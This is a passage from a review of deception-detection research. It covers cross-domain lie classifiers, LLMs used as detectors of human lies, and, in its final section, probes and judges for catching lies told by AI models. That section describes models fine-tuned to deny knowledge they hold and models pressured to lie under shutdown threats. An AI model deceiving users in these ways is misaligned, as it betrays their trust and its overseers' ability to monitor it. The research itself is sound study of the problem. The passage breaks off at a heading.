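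A more serious problem is that masking hides the topic but not the writer's style. After masking, signs of a truthful hotel or restaurant review included numbers, prices and brackets, and signs of a fake included "my", "I was" and "recommend". These could reflect who was writing rather than whether the review was fake, because paid workers wrote all the fakes. Only a test on fakes from another source would show whether the gain holds there too.

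### Counting specific details

Another approach is to choose features that a theory predicts will work on any topic. Reality monitoring theory predicts that invented accounts contain fewer details, and liars may also avoid details that someone could check. Vogler and Pearl (2019), in *Using linguistically-defined specific details to detect deception across domains*, used seven measures of specific detail: the number and length of descriptive prepositional phrases, the same two measures for adjectives, and counts of number words, proper nouns and consecutive nouns such as "airport shuttle".

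The data were hotel reviews, opinion essays and interviews in which 122 people answered twelve questions, switching between truth and lies after every three. Each classifier was trained on two of these datasets and tested on the third. The accuracies below can be calculated from the published recall figures because half of each test set was lies.

| Tested on | Features | Lies flagged | Truthful texts flagged | Accuracy |
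|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview answers | N-grams | 37% | 30% | 53.5% |
| Interview answers | Specific details | 81% | 78% | 51.5% |
| Hotel reviews | N-grams | 31% | 28% | 51.5% |
| Hotel reviews | Specific details | 49% | 39% | 55.0% |
| Essays | N-grams | 19% | 16% | 51.5% |
| Essays | Specific details | 82% | 73% | 54.5% |

In Vogler and Pearl's tests, the classifiers that used specific details caught more lies than the n-gram classifiers mainly because they flagged more texts overall, honest ones included. A lower cut-off would have made the n-gram classifiers do the same. The table therefore gives little support for Vogler and Pearl's conclusion that specific details are useful when missing a lie is worse than accusing an honest person. The average gain in accuracy was 1.5 points. On smaller changes, such as from positive to negative hotel reviews or to a new essay topic, average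 accuracy was 68 per cent with n-grams alone, 60 per cent with details alone and 69 per cent with both.

Counting named entities is a related way to measure checkable detail. Named entities are the names of particular people, places and organisations, and often also dates and amounts, and software can find them automatically. "Michigan Avenue" is easier to check than "the street". Vogler and Pearl describe a 2017 study by Kleinberg and others in which truthful hotel reviews had a higher proportion of named entities than fake ones, whether the reviews were positive or negative. But Loconte and colleagues calculate from earlier research that checkable details alone would give an accuracy of only about 60 per cent.

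This cue can also reverse. In a study of company conference calls about financial reports, which Vogler and Pearl also describe, deceptive statements were more specific than truthful ones. Executives can lie in detail because they know many real figures, just as hotel employees know their own hotel. The amount of detail may depend more on what speakers know than on whether they are lying.

Grammatical features have worked better than single words on new topics. According to Vogler and Pearl, Feng and others used rules of sentence structure on the essays of Mihalcea and Strapparava and got F1 scores of 67 to 71 per cent on unseen topics, compared with 54 to 62 per cent for single words. However, all of those essays came from one collection. For reviews, *Online Deception Detection Refueled by Real World Data Collection* (2017) found that measures of advertising language improved detection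 across four domains. These measures suit fake reviews meant to sell a product, but there is no reason to expect false testimony to resemble advertising.

### Training on several datasets at once

A classifier trained on many datasets should rely less on the peculiarities of any one of them. Hernández-Castañeda, Calvo and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Cross-domain deception detection using support vector networks* with five datasets: hotel reviews, Amazon book reviews and three sets of essays. Their classifier used the words in each text and 600 automatically detected groups of words that tend to occur together.

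| Dataset tested | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 90.9% | 50.6% |
| Book reviews | 94.9% | 59.3% |
| Abortion essays | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Best friend essays | 87.0% | 64.0% |
| Death penalty essays | 80.0% | 55.0% |

Pooling four datasets did not produce a usable classifier for the fifth. The researchers got slightly better results for some datasets by choosing the best of 14 combinations of features and classifiers, but these results are inflated because they chose after seeing the test results.

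They also merged all five datasets and ran five-fold cross-validation on the whole collection, which gave 76.3 per cent accuracy. Each test text was new, but the training data included four-fifths of the dataset it came from, so the classifier could learn separate rules for hotels, books and essays. Training on data from the new domain is called adaptation. It can be useful, but a good score after adaptation does not show that the classifier would work on a sixth dataset.

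Average accuracy, weighted by dataset size, was 89 per cent for separate classifiers, 76 per cent for the merged one and 55 per cent on unseen datasets. Pooling therefore lowered accuracy by 13 points even on datasets the classifier had trained on. Conflicting cues could explain this drop, because a linear classifier has to give "I" a single weight even if the word is a sign of lying in one dataset and of honesty in another.

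Other studies have reported small gains from adaptation. *Deception Detection with Feature-Augmentation by soft Domain Transfer* (2023) borrowed features learned from other kinds of text and improved on single-domain classifiers by up to 6.6 per cent. *Exploring Deceptive Domain Transfer Strategies* trained models jointly on fake news, rumours and fake reviews, and improved F1 by up to 5.3 per cent. Both used labelled examples from the domain being tested. People who spread fake news and rumours may believe them, in which case they are not lying.

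A researcher can train on the most similar dataset available instead of pooling them all. In tests on five domains, *Deception Detection Within and Across Domains* found that accuracy fell as domains became less similar, and used a measure of the distance between domains to choose the training data. But more similar vocabulary doesn't always mean better transfer. Of the three essay topics in Vogler and Pearl's tests, abortion was the furthest from its training data in vocabulary, yet the n-gram classifier did best on it. Classifiers trained on fake reviews written for pay also failed on Yelp reviews of the same hotels.

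### Penalising features that reveal the dataset

Domain adaptation usually means training on labelled texts from one domain and unlabelled texts from another. In the best-known version, adversarial training, a neural network learns features that are useful for the task but don't show which dataset a text came from. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced this method for neural networks in general.

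The network turns each text into a list of features. One classifier uses these features to predict the label, and a second uses them to predict the dataset. Each classifier has a loss, a number that is higher the worse its predictions are. Both classifiers try to reduce their own loss, but the part of the network that produces the features tries to minimise

label loss − λ × dataset loss

Because of the minus sign, features that make the dataset hard to guess lower the total loss, and λ (lambda) sets by how much. Suppose one set of features gives a label loss of 0.30 and a dataset loss of 0.10, because it nearly always reveals the dataset. Another gives a label loss of 0.40 and a dataset loss of 0.69, which is the loss from assigning a probability of one half to each of two equally large datasets. If λ is 0, the first set has the lower total, 0.30 against 0.40. If λ is 0.5, the totals are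 0.25 and about 0.06, so training favors the second set, which is less accurate on the training data but may transfer better.

Making the features carry no information about the dataset can remove real signs of lying if one dataset contains more lies than the other, because the classifier then has to flag the same share of texts in both. About 5 per cent of Diplomacy messages are lies, compared with 80 per cent of the answers in *Box of Lies*. Whatever share the classifier flags, its error rates on the two datasets must add up to at least 75 per cent. For example, if it flags 5 per cent of texts, it gets at least 75 per cent of the *Box of Lies* answers wrong.

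*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a more general such limit that also covers features that only partly hide which dataset a text came from. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that when two datasets have different shares of each label, matching their features more closely raises the minimum combined error.

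Balancing the datasets removes this limit but does not guarantee that a classifier will transfer. Suppose half of the texts in each of two datasets use "I" often, and these texts are the lies in the first dataset and the truths in the second. The use of "I" then doesn't help predict which dataset a text came from, so the penalty doesn't discourage the classifier from relying on it. A classifier that learns this cue from the first dataset will misclassify every text in the second.

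The penalty also cannot fix a dataset like Ott's hotel reviews, in which paid workers wrote all the fake reviews and none of the genuine ones, because a network that removes information about whether a paid worker wrote a review also removes information about whether the review is fake.

Recent methods combine several of these ideas. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised domain adaptation method for cross-domain deceptive reviews detection*, used BERT on masked and unmasked versions of each review and trained it to reduce the differences between domains. Their method beat the alternatives they tested on two datasets. Gupta, Kashyap and Jindal (2026), in *Enhancing Trust in Online Reviews*, combined masking with machine-generated training examples suited to the new domain. They report average gains over strong alternatives of 21.7 per cent in accuracy and 24.3 per cent in F1 across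 twelve cross-domain tests. A gain of 21.7 per cent would raise accuracy from 55 per cent to 67 per cent if it is relative, or to almost 77 per cent if it is in percentage points.

Those gains are larger than the others described here, but they are for transfer between kinds of online review. Gupta and colleagues also used their system to label a new set of healthcare reviews. Training on those labels has the same problem as training on labels from Yelp's filter.

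The improvement was smaller in a harder test. *DecepGPT*, which uses video and sound as well as words, was trained on two of three datasets and tested on the third, with each dataset used once for testing. Adding two components to the basic model raised average accuracy from 51.9 to 60.1 per cent. This is better than chance, but the system would still be wrong about two times in five.

### A few labelled examples from the new domain

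Labelled texts from the new domain, unlike unlabelled ones, can show whether the classifier's cues are reversed there. Suppose a classifier gets 35 per cent of 50 new texts right. The margin of error is about 13 points, so its cues are very probably reversed, and switching its answers would give about 65 per cent accuracy. A sample this small is less useful for judging a weak classifier, because it cannot reliably distinguish 60 per cent accuracy from chance.

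New labels can also help in choosing a better cut-off, as long as the classifier already scores lies higher than truths. On interview answers, the specific-detail classifier flagged 81 per cent of lies and 78 per cent of truths, so a new cut-off would have done little to improve it.

The labels can also be used for further training. In *FinFakeBERT*, Fazlija, Bakiji and Dauti (2025) fine-tuned BERT first on a large set of fake news from many domains and then on a small set of fake financial news. For lies, the merged test by Hernández-Castañeda and colleagues suggests how much new labels might help. Including the tested domain in the training data raised accuracy from 55 to 76 per cent. But this took about 640 labelled hotel reviews and 160 essays on each topic, so it doesn't show how much 50 labels would help.

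Good labels are hard to get because people are poor at recognising lies and researchers need a new collection procedure for each domain, as Sánchez-Junquera and colleagues point out. Cao and colleagues call it unrealistic to label data for every kind of product or service. Fifty fake hotel reviews would cost only 50 dollars at Ott's rate, but they would be fakes written by paid workers. To identify the fakes that a website actually receives, researchers need confessions, recruitment posts or similar evidence. A review site may do better to look at its reviewers' behaviour, which was a stronger signal on Yelp than their wording.

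### One corpus and one general model

Researchers have wanted a shared dataset of lies since at least 2015, when Fitzpatrick and colleagues listed one among the field's open questions. Loconte and colleagues now propose a single large corpus in many languages and competitions in which teams work on the same data. *SVC 2025* (2025) is already such a competition for video and sound, and it includes tests across datasets.

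Their more ambitious proposal is a foundation model of deception, a language model fine-tuned on all the available datasets. Other researchers could adapt it to their own domain instead of training a new classifier on a few hundred texts. If its training data were varied enough, the model might learn cues that hold across topics, languages and kinds of lie.

Parts of such a corpus exist, including the Deception Archive. In *Domain-Agnostic Adapter Architecture for Deception Detection*, Boumber, Qachfar and Verma released about 100,000 honest and misleading statements from seven domains and a method for adapting language models to them. Verma, Dershowitz and colleagues (2024) also report evidence that knowledge transfers between forms of deception such as phishing, job scams and fake news. But these are mostly attempts to trick strangers online, and may have more in common with one another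 than with a false alibi.

A corpus built from existing data would be far from representative. In the review by Loconte and colleagues, 82 per cent of reports used English data, 64 per cent studied complete fabrications and 42 per cent studied fake reviews. Many of the datasets also use paid writers for the fake texts and take the genuine ones from elsewhere, so a larger model trained on all of them could become better at recognising paid writers rather than lies.

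Lies may also share no common signal for a classifier to learn. Vogler and Pearl cite extensive psychological research suggesting that a general verbal cue to deception is unlikely to exist, and some cues indicate lying in one dataset and honesty in another. Loconte and colleagues cite evidence that some cues carry over between domains, but only within the same language. People lie for different reasons, with different amounts of knowledge and preparation, and these differences may affect their wording more than the lying does.

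A classifier might still transfer without a single reliable cue, because a large model can combine cues and change how it uses them depending on the context. It could treat "I" as a sign of lying in a hotel review and of honesty in a book review. But it might only learn a separate rule for each domain in its training data and have none for a new domain. Consistent with this, in an early attempt at pooled fine-tuning, the accuracy of Google's language model FLAN-T5 fell sharply on accounts that mixed truth and lies.

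A convincing test of a general model would hold out whole groups of similar datasets, such as everything written by paid workers or every dataset in one language. Holding out one set of hotel reviews while training on several others would be much too easy. The model would also need to have a higher AUC, or a higher average F1 across both classes, than a classifier trained only on the most similar remaining dataset.

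## Large language models as detectors of human lies

Researchers either fine-tune large language models to detect lies or prompt them without further training. A fine-tuned model can learn whatever separates truths from lies in its training data, including confounds, while a prompted model relies mostly on what it had already learned. Fine-tuned models have scored well on texts like their training data and near chance on others. Prompted models have often stayed near chance, and changing the prompt has mostly changed how many texts they label deceptive. The review by Loconte and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from large language models, but it had only 12 reports on them to pool.

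### Fine-tuning on opinions, stories and plans

Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned FLAN-T5, which Google released in 2022, in two sizes called small and base. Both are tiny by current standards. The researchers used three English datasets:

- 2,500 opinions from the DecOp collection, half of them false
- 5,506 stories about personal events, about half written from memory and the rest invented from a summary of somebody else's event
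- 1,640 descriptions of plans for the coming week, about half of them false

The invented stories are doubtful examples of lies. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* points out that the people who collected them were comparing memory with imagination, not studying deception.

The researchers first trained and tested the model on a single dataset, then trained it on two datasets and tested it on the third, and finally trained and tested it on all three pooled. In the first and last cases, they used ten-fold cross-validation and kept each person's opinions in the same fold. The table compares the model's accuracy with that of a simple word-count classifier.

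| Model and training data | Opinions | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, same dataset | 76.2% | 57.6% | 67.1% |
| FLAN-T5 small, same dataset | 80.6% | 76.9% | 71.5% |
| FLAN-T5 base, same dataset | 82.6% | 80.6% | 71.5% |
| FLAN-T5 small, the other two datasets | 53.1% | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| FLAN-T5 base, the other two datasets | 49.4% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| FLAN-T5 small, all three pooled | 79.0% | 75.7% | 69.3% |
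| FLAN-T5 base, all three pooled | 82.7% | 79.9% | 72.3% |

When trained and tested on the same dataset, the base model beat a word-count classifier by 23 points on stories, 6 on opinions and 4 on plans. These scores may be slightly too high because the researchers chose some training settings by comparing accuracy on the test data.

Neither model reached 56 per cent accuracy on a dataset that was missing from its training data, a result Loconte and colleagues call chance. The results on stories and plans are slightly too high to be luck, given the number of texts, so some of what the models learned may have carried over, but far too little to be useful.

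Differences in wording may explain this. True opinions and stories were longer than false ones, but true plans were shorter. True stories and plans used more concrete words than false ones, while true opinions used fewer. A model that learned from stories and plans to associate concrete words with truth would therefore tend to misjudge opinions, where the base model had its lowest score.

The results look better when the three datasets are pooled. The small model was then 75.5 per cent accurate and the base model 79.3 per cent, which Loconte and colleagues treat as evidence that language models can generalise across contexts. But the training data always included nine-tenths of each dataset, and an opinion on abortion, a 250-word story about a concert and a 50-word plan to go swimming are easy to tell apart. The model could therefore learn separate rules for each dataset, as in the merged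 test by Hernández-Castañeda and colleagues.

The scores fit that explanation. If the three kinds of lie shared useful signs, pooling should have helped most with plans, because it increased the training data from about 1,500 texts to nearly 8,700. But the base model's accuracy on plans rose by only 0.7 points, well within the variation between folds.

The base model did learn several datasets at once with almost no loss in performance, unlike the linear classifier in that earlier test. But it still needs training examples of each new kind of lie, and the model trained on the pooled datasets also did poorly when Loconte and Kleinberg later tested it on accounts that mixed truth and lies.

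### Labelling by belief instead of fact

For the DeFaBel corpora, the researchers behind *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* compared each argument with what its writer believed. They picked 30 topics on which people held divided beliefs, mostly common misconceptions, such as whether camels store fat or water in their humps. (They store fat.)

| Writer believes | Writer argues for | The argument is | Label |
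|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | Fat | Correct | Truthful |
| Fat | Water | Wrong | Deceptive |
| Water | Water | Wrong | Truthful |
| Water | Fat | Correct | Deceptive |

In the original German corpus, participants argued for a claim the researchers gave them and then reported their own belief. This produced 1,031 arguments, 643 of them deceptive. However, people may come to believe a claim by arguing for it, and their argument would then count as truthful.

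For a second German corpus (968 arguments) and an English one (804), participants first chose a statement they strongly believed and gave their reasons. They then wrote one argument for it and one for the opposite, in random order. The researchers told them that the arguments would appear in a public forum and that convincing ones would earn a bonus, although everyone received the bonus. The same people wrote both truthful and deceptive arguments, on the same topics and under nearly the same instructions, which removes most of the confounds that affect fake reviews.

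### Three kinds of model on seven datasets

The researchers tested three kinds of model on DeFaBel and four older English datasets. Four simple classifiers used measures of wording such as pronouns, emotion words and readability. The researchers also fine-tuned a transformer on the raw text, using RoBERTa for English and a similar model for German. Finally, they prompted the large language models Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 14B and GPT-4o mini, all released in 2024. The "B" in a model's name stands for billions of parameters, the weights that training adjusts.

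For each dataset, they trained on some topics and tested on the others, so the only confounds that could still raise accuracy were those shared by the whole dataset. The table shows accuracy on the unseen topics, using a simple prompt for the prompted models.

| Dataset | Always choosing the larger class | Four simple classifiers | Fine-tuned transformer | Four prompted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
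| DeFaBel, English | 50% | 47–53% | 53% | 47–52% |
| DeFaBel, German, original | 57% | 52–58% | 57% | 43–51% |
| DeFaBel, German, second | 50% | 46–53% | 55% | 46–55% |
| American and Indian essays | 50% | 57–66% | 62% | 49–51% |
| DecOp opinions | 50% | 71–74% | 78% | 50–62% |
| Plans for the coming week | 55% | 62–63% | 70% | 54–57% |
| Single sentences on any subject | 51% | 58% | 72% | 56–71% |

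The trained models beat chance on all four older datasets, but no model clearly beat it on DeFaBel. The fine-tuned transformer scored 57 per cent on the original German corpus by labelling every argument deceptive.

The DeFaBel test sets have only 150 to 203 arguments, so accuracies measured on them have a margin of error of 7 or 8 points. But cross-validation on the larger training portions of the two balanced corpora also gave accuracies of only 46 to 54 per cent. A shortage of training data doesn't explain the failure either, since the English corpus had 654 training arguments, not many fewer than the 800 essays from which the simple classifiers learned something.

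The researchers also found no significant correlations between the wording measures and the labels in DeFaBel, partly because DeFaBel is small. A correlation of 0.04 was significant in a dataset of 7,168 single sentences, while one of 0.09 was not significant in the English DeFaBel corpus. Length had a correlation of about 0.09 with the label, in the same direction, in both balanced corpora. A cue that weak would give an accuracy of about 54 per cent on its own, so DeFaBel may contain signs of lying that are too faint to be of much use.

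The published correlations for plans appear to have the wrong sign. They imply that true plans are longer than false ones and use "I" more often, but Loconte and colleagues found the opposite in the same 1,640 texts, with an equally large effect for length. If the labels were swapped, the cues are even less consistent across datasets than the paper reports.

These results are compatible with the conclusion of *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* that earlier successes came largely from how the data were collected, but they don't prove it. In DecOp, people were stating an opinion, and those who meant it used "I" more (a correlation of 0.30 with truth). In DeFaBel, both honest and dishonest writers were trying to win an argument about camels or gluten, and their use of "I" was almost unrelated to honesty. The change of task could have removed a real sign of lying along with the confounds.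 The researchers suggest that liars and debaters may write alike, and that their findings may not extend to lies with serious consequences.

### Prompts, reasoning and model size

The simple prompt told each model to judge intention over accuracy, because an author might sincerely believe something false. Even so, the four models found only 4 to 15 per cent of the lies in the English DeFaBel test, because they labelled nearly everything truthful. GPT-4o mini labelled all 328 of the test plans truthful. (One of the paper's tables has it labelling them all deceptive, but the more detailed results for the same prompt contradict this.)

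A longer prompt listed things to look for, such as contradictions and vague language. Other versions added four labelled examples from the same dataset. On DecOp, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 51 per cent with the simple prompt to 66 per cent with the longer one, and to 76 per cent with examples similar in meaning to the text being classified. Llama 3.1 8B reached 80 per cent with four randomly chosen examples, slightly above the fine-tuned transformer. On the English DeFaBel corpus, GPT-4o mini scored 47, 47 and 49 per cent with the same three prompts.

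Examples helped on a dataset where trained classifiers also did well. Because the examples came from that dataset, the model could have learned the dataset's peculiarities from them, so the gain is not evidence that it can detect lies in general.

The researchers then asked the models to reason step by step before giving a verdict. The table compares the longer prompt with and without this instruction on the English DeFaBel test.

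| Model | Reasoning first? | Lies labelled deceptive | Truths labelled deceptive | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | No | 10% | 14% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 86% | 90% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 19% | 15% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 57% | 55% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 23% | 29% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 41% | 43% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 12% | 8% | 52.0% |
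| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 16% | 16% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 12% | 11% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 17% | 8% | 54.7% |

On DeFaBel, instructing Mistral to reason made it switch from labelling almost all texts truthful to labelling almost all of them deceptive, with little change in accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini shifted in the same direction, but less. The larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, still labelled most texts truthful. On DecOp, the same instruction lowered Mistral's accuracy from 70 to 53 per cent.

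Larger models were little more accurate than smaller ones, and sometimes less. On DecOp, with the best prompt, GPT-4o was 58 per cent accurate and GPT-4o mini 76 per cent, while Llama 3.3 70B was 68 per cent accurate and the 8B model 80 per cent. On single sentences, the larger Llama did better than the smaller one, with 76 per cent against 71.

The low DecOp scores may understate the larger models' ability to detect lies. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o flagged only 28 of 500 opinions as deceptive, and 26 of those were lies. It could evidently distinguish some lies from truths, but its threshold for calling a text deceptive was extremely high. If the researchers had asked for probabilities instead of verdicts, they could have calculated AUC and seen whether larger models rank lies above truths more reliably.

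All of these models date from 2024. The results cover only ordinary models that were prompted to reason, not later models trained to reason at length.

### Truth bias and the proportion of lies

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) describes earlier tests in which truth bias varied with the material. In 2024, Markowitz and Hancock found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard were about as accurate as people but labelled nearly every statement truthful, even when the prompt tried to make them suspicious. A substantial bias remained when the models were told the real proportion of lies. In 2025, Markowitz and Levine tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on videos. It leaned towards "truthful" for people describing their friends, but strongly towards "deceptive" for students denying that they had cheated in a trivia game. Telling the model to act as an FBI agent or an undergraduate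 made no meaningful difference.

The 2026 study used two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3, and two from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each judged 700 statements from Ott's hotel reviews, the Miami opinions about friends, the court clips and two sets of interviews about cheating. The researchers wrote seven prompts, each based on a psychological theory of deception, and ran every prompt with and without passages retrieved from that theory's literature. This gave 39,200 judgements.

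The models' average accuracy was 54.6 per cent, close to the 54 per cent that Bond and DePaulo found for people. The retrieved passages made no difference to accuracy. The models labelled between 32 and 88 per cent of statements truthful, depending on the choice of theory, but their accuracy varied only between 51 and 59 per cent.

The accuracy figures can be misleading, as three of the theories show. Truth-default theory holds that people presume others are honest and are usually right to do so. The details-and-complications approach predicts that honest accounts will contain more details and complications. The verifiability approach predicts that honest people will offer details that someone could check. The last column averages the two success rates, which gives the accuracy on a balanced test.

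| Prompt | Truths labelled correctly | Lies labelled correctly | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory | 88.7% | 12.8% | 57.9% | 50.8% |
| Details and complications | 54.8% | 64.6% | 58.8% | 59.7% |
| Verifiability approach | 39.4% | 78.3% | 55.2% | 58.9% |
| "Truthful" every time | 100% | 0% | 59.4% | 50.0% |

The 700 statements included more truths (416) than lies (284) because few of the students in the cheating interviews were lying. Answering "truthful" every time would therefore have been more accurate than using any of the seven theories. Markowitz and Levine list truth-default theory among the most accurate, but its accuracy came almost entirely from giving the more common answer. The other two prompts helped the models tell truths from lies, but only slightly.

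If a share p of the statements are lies, then

accuracy = (1 − p) × share of truths labelled correctly + p × share of lies labelled correctly

If 5 per cent of the statements were lies, the truth-default prompt would be 85 per cent accurate and the verifiability prompt 41 per cent. If 90 per cent were lies, they would be 20 and 74 per cent accurate, although the models' ability to tell lies from truths would be the same. A test of a truth-biased model therefore needs to report success rates for both lies and truths, and comparisons between studies with different proportions of lies should not rely on accuracy.

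The small advantage of the details-and-complications prompt came mainly from hotel reviews. Without retrieved passages, the prompt was 71 per cent accurate on these reviews, compared with 56 per cent on court clips and 52 per cent on opinions about friends. It may have worked on the reviews by detecting that the paid writers did not know the hotels, which would explain why it helped so little with opinions about friends.

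Claude Sonnet 4.6 was significantly more accurate than the other three models, but it also labelled more statements as truthful. In a sample with more truths than lies, that bias raises accuracy by itself, so this comparison doesn't show that Claude was better at recognising lies. Current models may exceed the four models' average of 54.6 per cent, since two of the four were more than two years old when the study appeared, and none of the studies described here tested the strongest models of late 2026.

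### Detecting lies or checking facts

A language model has learned many facts about the world, so it can detect some lies by flagging statements that are false or unlikely. But this method mislabels honest people who are mistaken as liars, and it misses liars whose claims are believable or happen to be true.

The explanations that Mistral 7B gave for its errors suggest that it was doing something of this kind. Across the English DeFaBel corpus, it labelled 72 honest arguments deceptive, and in 58 cases the reason it gave was misinformation or a misrepresentation of facts or science. These were honest writers who apparently had their facts wrong, exactly the people the prompt had warned about. (The paper's table lists false alarms and missed lies under each other's headings, but the totals show which is which.)

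However, Mistral did not check facts reliably. The paper includes four arguments about camels, one for each combination of belief and claim. The model labelled all four truthful and described each as accurate, although two supported the claim that the humps store water and two the claim that they store fat. A confident, plausible argument seems to have been enough for a truthful verdict. The model's explanations are imperfect evidence of how it reached its verdicts, because the prompt required the verdict before the reason.

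The results on single sentences support the same conclusion. These sentences average only nine words, which leaves little room for a style of lying to show, and the simple classifiers reached just 58 per cent on them. Mistral reached 71 per cent without training on the dataset, probably in large part because it recognised claims that were false or odd.

Another possible shortcut is remembering the case. Markowitz and Levine describe a 2025 study by Miah and others in which language models such as GPT-4o were nearly 80 per cent accurate on the court clips but only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. Some of the clips come from famous trials, and the transcripts contain names, so a model that recognised Jodi Arias's testimony could recall the verdict. The speakers' different roles could also explain the high score, and the accuracy figures alone can't distinguish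 these explanations from an ability to detect lies.

DeFaBel's design can separate lie detection from fact-checking. In the balanced corpora, each person writes one argument for their belief and one against it. Suppose a program has access to every relevant fact and, without looking for signs of lying, labels arguments for true claims truthful and arguments for false claims deceptive. It labels both of a person's arguments correctly if their belief is correct, and both wrongly if it is mistaken. Its accuracy is therefore the share of writers whose beliefs are correct. If 70 of 100 writers are right about camels, it scores 70 per cent.

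Scoring writers with correct beliefs separately from writers with mistaken ones would expose this. The fact-checker would get 100 per cent for the first group and zero for the second, while a program that responded to signs of lying would beat chance in both. Researchers could also give a model only the claim, such as "camels store water in their humps", without the argument for it. If the model's accuracy doesn't drop, the wording of the argument contributed nothing to it.

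Plausibility is harder to control because there are no correct answers to check it against. Researchers could have people rate how likely each statement is, without mentioning lies, and then test the model on pairs of truths and lies with equal ratings. They could also stage new events that no model could have read about. The errands assigned in sealed envelopes would suit this second approach well, because both errands were believable and a model could not look up which students had done which.

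## Classifiers that label AI outputs deceptive

Language models sometimes deceive the people they talk to, and researchers have built classifiers to detect it. Liars' Bench, a collection of test data published by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues in 2025, counts a reply as a lie if the model asserts something it believes to be false. It defines a model's belief as the answer it consistently gives when it has no reason to lie. Classifiers for these lies often fail in the same way as classifiers for human lies. They can be almost perfect on lies like those in their training data but near chance, or worse, on others.

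### Text, activations and training examples

A text-based detector uses what a model wrote to classify whether it lied. The detector can be a second language model prompted to do this, usually called a judge, or a model fine-tuned for the same task. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a judge can read that too.

A probe is a small classifier that works from a language model's activations. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. A typical probe averages these lists over the tokens of a reply, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, just as a linear classifier does with word counts. Two replies of "I do not know the answer" have the same word counts but can have different activations, because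 activations also depend on the question before the reply and on how the model processed that question.

Some detectors fall between the two. One kind uses the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Another asks the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspected lie and classifies the pattern of its answers.

Researchers get deceptive examples in four main ways.

| Source | What the deceptive examples are | What else may separate them from the honest ones |
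|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Statements that follow a prompt to be deceptive | The prompt |
| Role-play | Answers given in the role of, say, a spin doctor | The role's manner of speaking |
| Models trained to deceive | Denials by a model fine-tuned to keep a secret | The topic of the secret |
| Uninstructed deception | Lies in a scenario that gives the model a reason to lie | The scenario, or errors in judging who lied |

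Training examples made by instructing a model to be deceptive may not contain any lies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which researchers give the model one of two prompts, "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" or the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest". They then supply the reply themselves and discard the activations of its last five tokens. If the reply is a sentence about the blue whale, the probe learns from the activations for "The blue whale is the", before the sentence has become true or false. It therefore learns to recognise the effect of the prompt.

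In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had models role-play dozens of characters and answer the same 30 questions as each one. Subtracting the honest characters' average activations from the deceptive characters' gives a direction, which researchers can use as the weights of a probe without any labelled lies.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to deceive. For one type, they told a model in its prompt that the user was female, and that it should use this knowledge but deny having it. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting conversations with the prompt removed, so that it behaved this way without being told to.

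Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried to collect lies that were closer to spontaneous ones. They asked models a question neutrally and then again under pressure, such as a threat to shut the model down if it did too well at chess, and looked for second answers that contradicted the first. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families across twelve such settings, although in some settings the prompt told the model to lie.

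### Truth probes and the problem of negation

The first well-known probes of this kind detected falsehood, not lying. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, fed true and false statements to two language models and trained a small neural network on the models' activations. As *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes, they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, much as Mihalcea and Strapparava had done with essays. The models were not lying, because the researchers supplied the statements, so the probe could at best show whether a model represented a statement as true.

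Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that these probes misclassified negated versions of the statements they were trained on. Testing on a held-out topic cannot expose this problem if the statements on every topic have the same form. The invented numbers below show how the problem can arise.

| Statement | True? | First activation | Second activation |
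|---|---|---|---|
| The sky is blue | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| The sky is green | No | −1 | −1 |
| The sky is not green | Yes | +1 | −1 |
| The sky is not blue | No | −1 | +1 |

Only the first activation tracks truth in all four rows. Both track it in the first two, so a probe trained on those rows could rely on either. If it relies on the second, it will misclassify every negated statement.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, fixed this by finding one direction for truth and another for polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated) and classifying statements using only those two directions. This worked because they knew which cue was misleading and had examples in which it did not match the truth. For a new kind of lie, researchers seldom know the misleading cue or have such examples.

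Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested a version of this repair on a model's own lies. They trained probes on fabrications and tested them on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench. The repaired probe had an average AUC of 0.48, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary one, so confusion over negation was evidently not what stopped these probes from transferring.

### Probes trained on instructions

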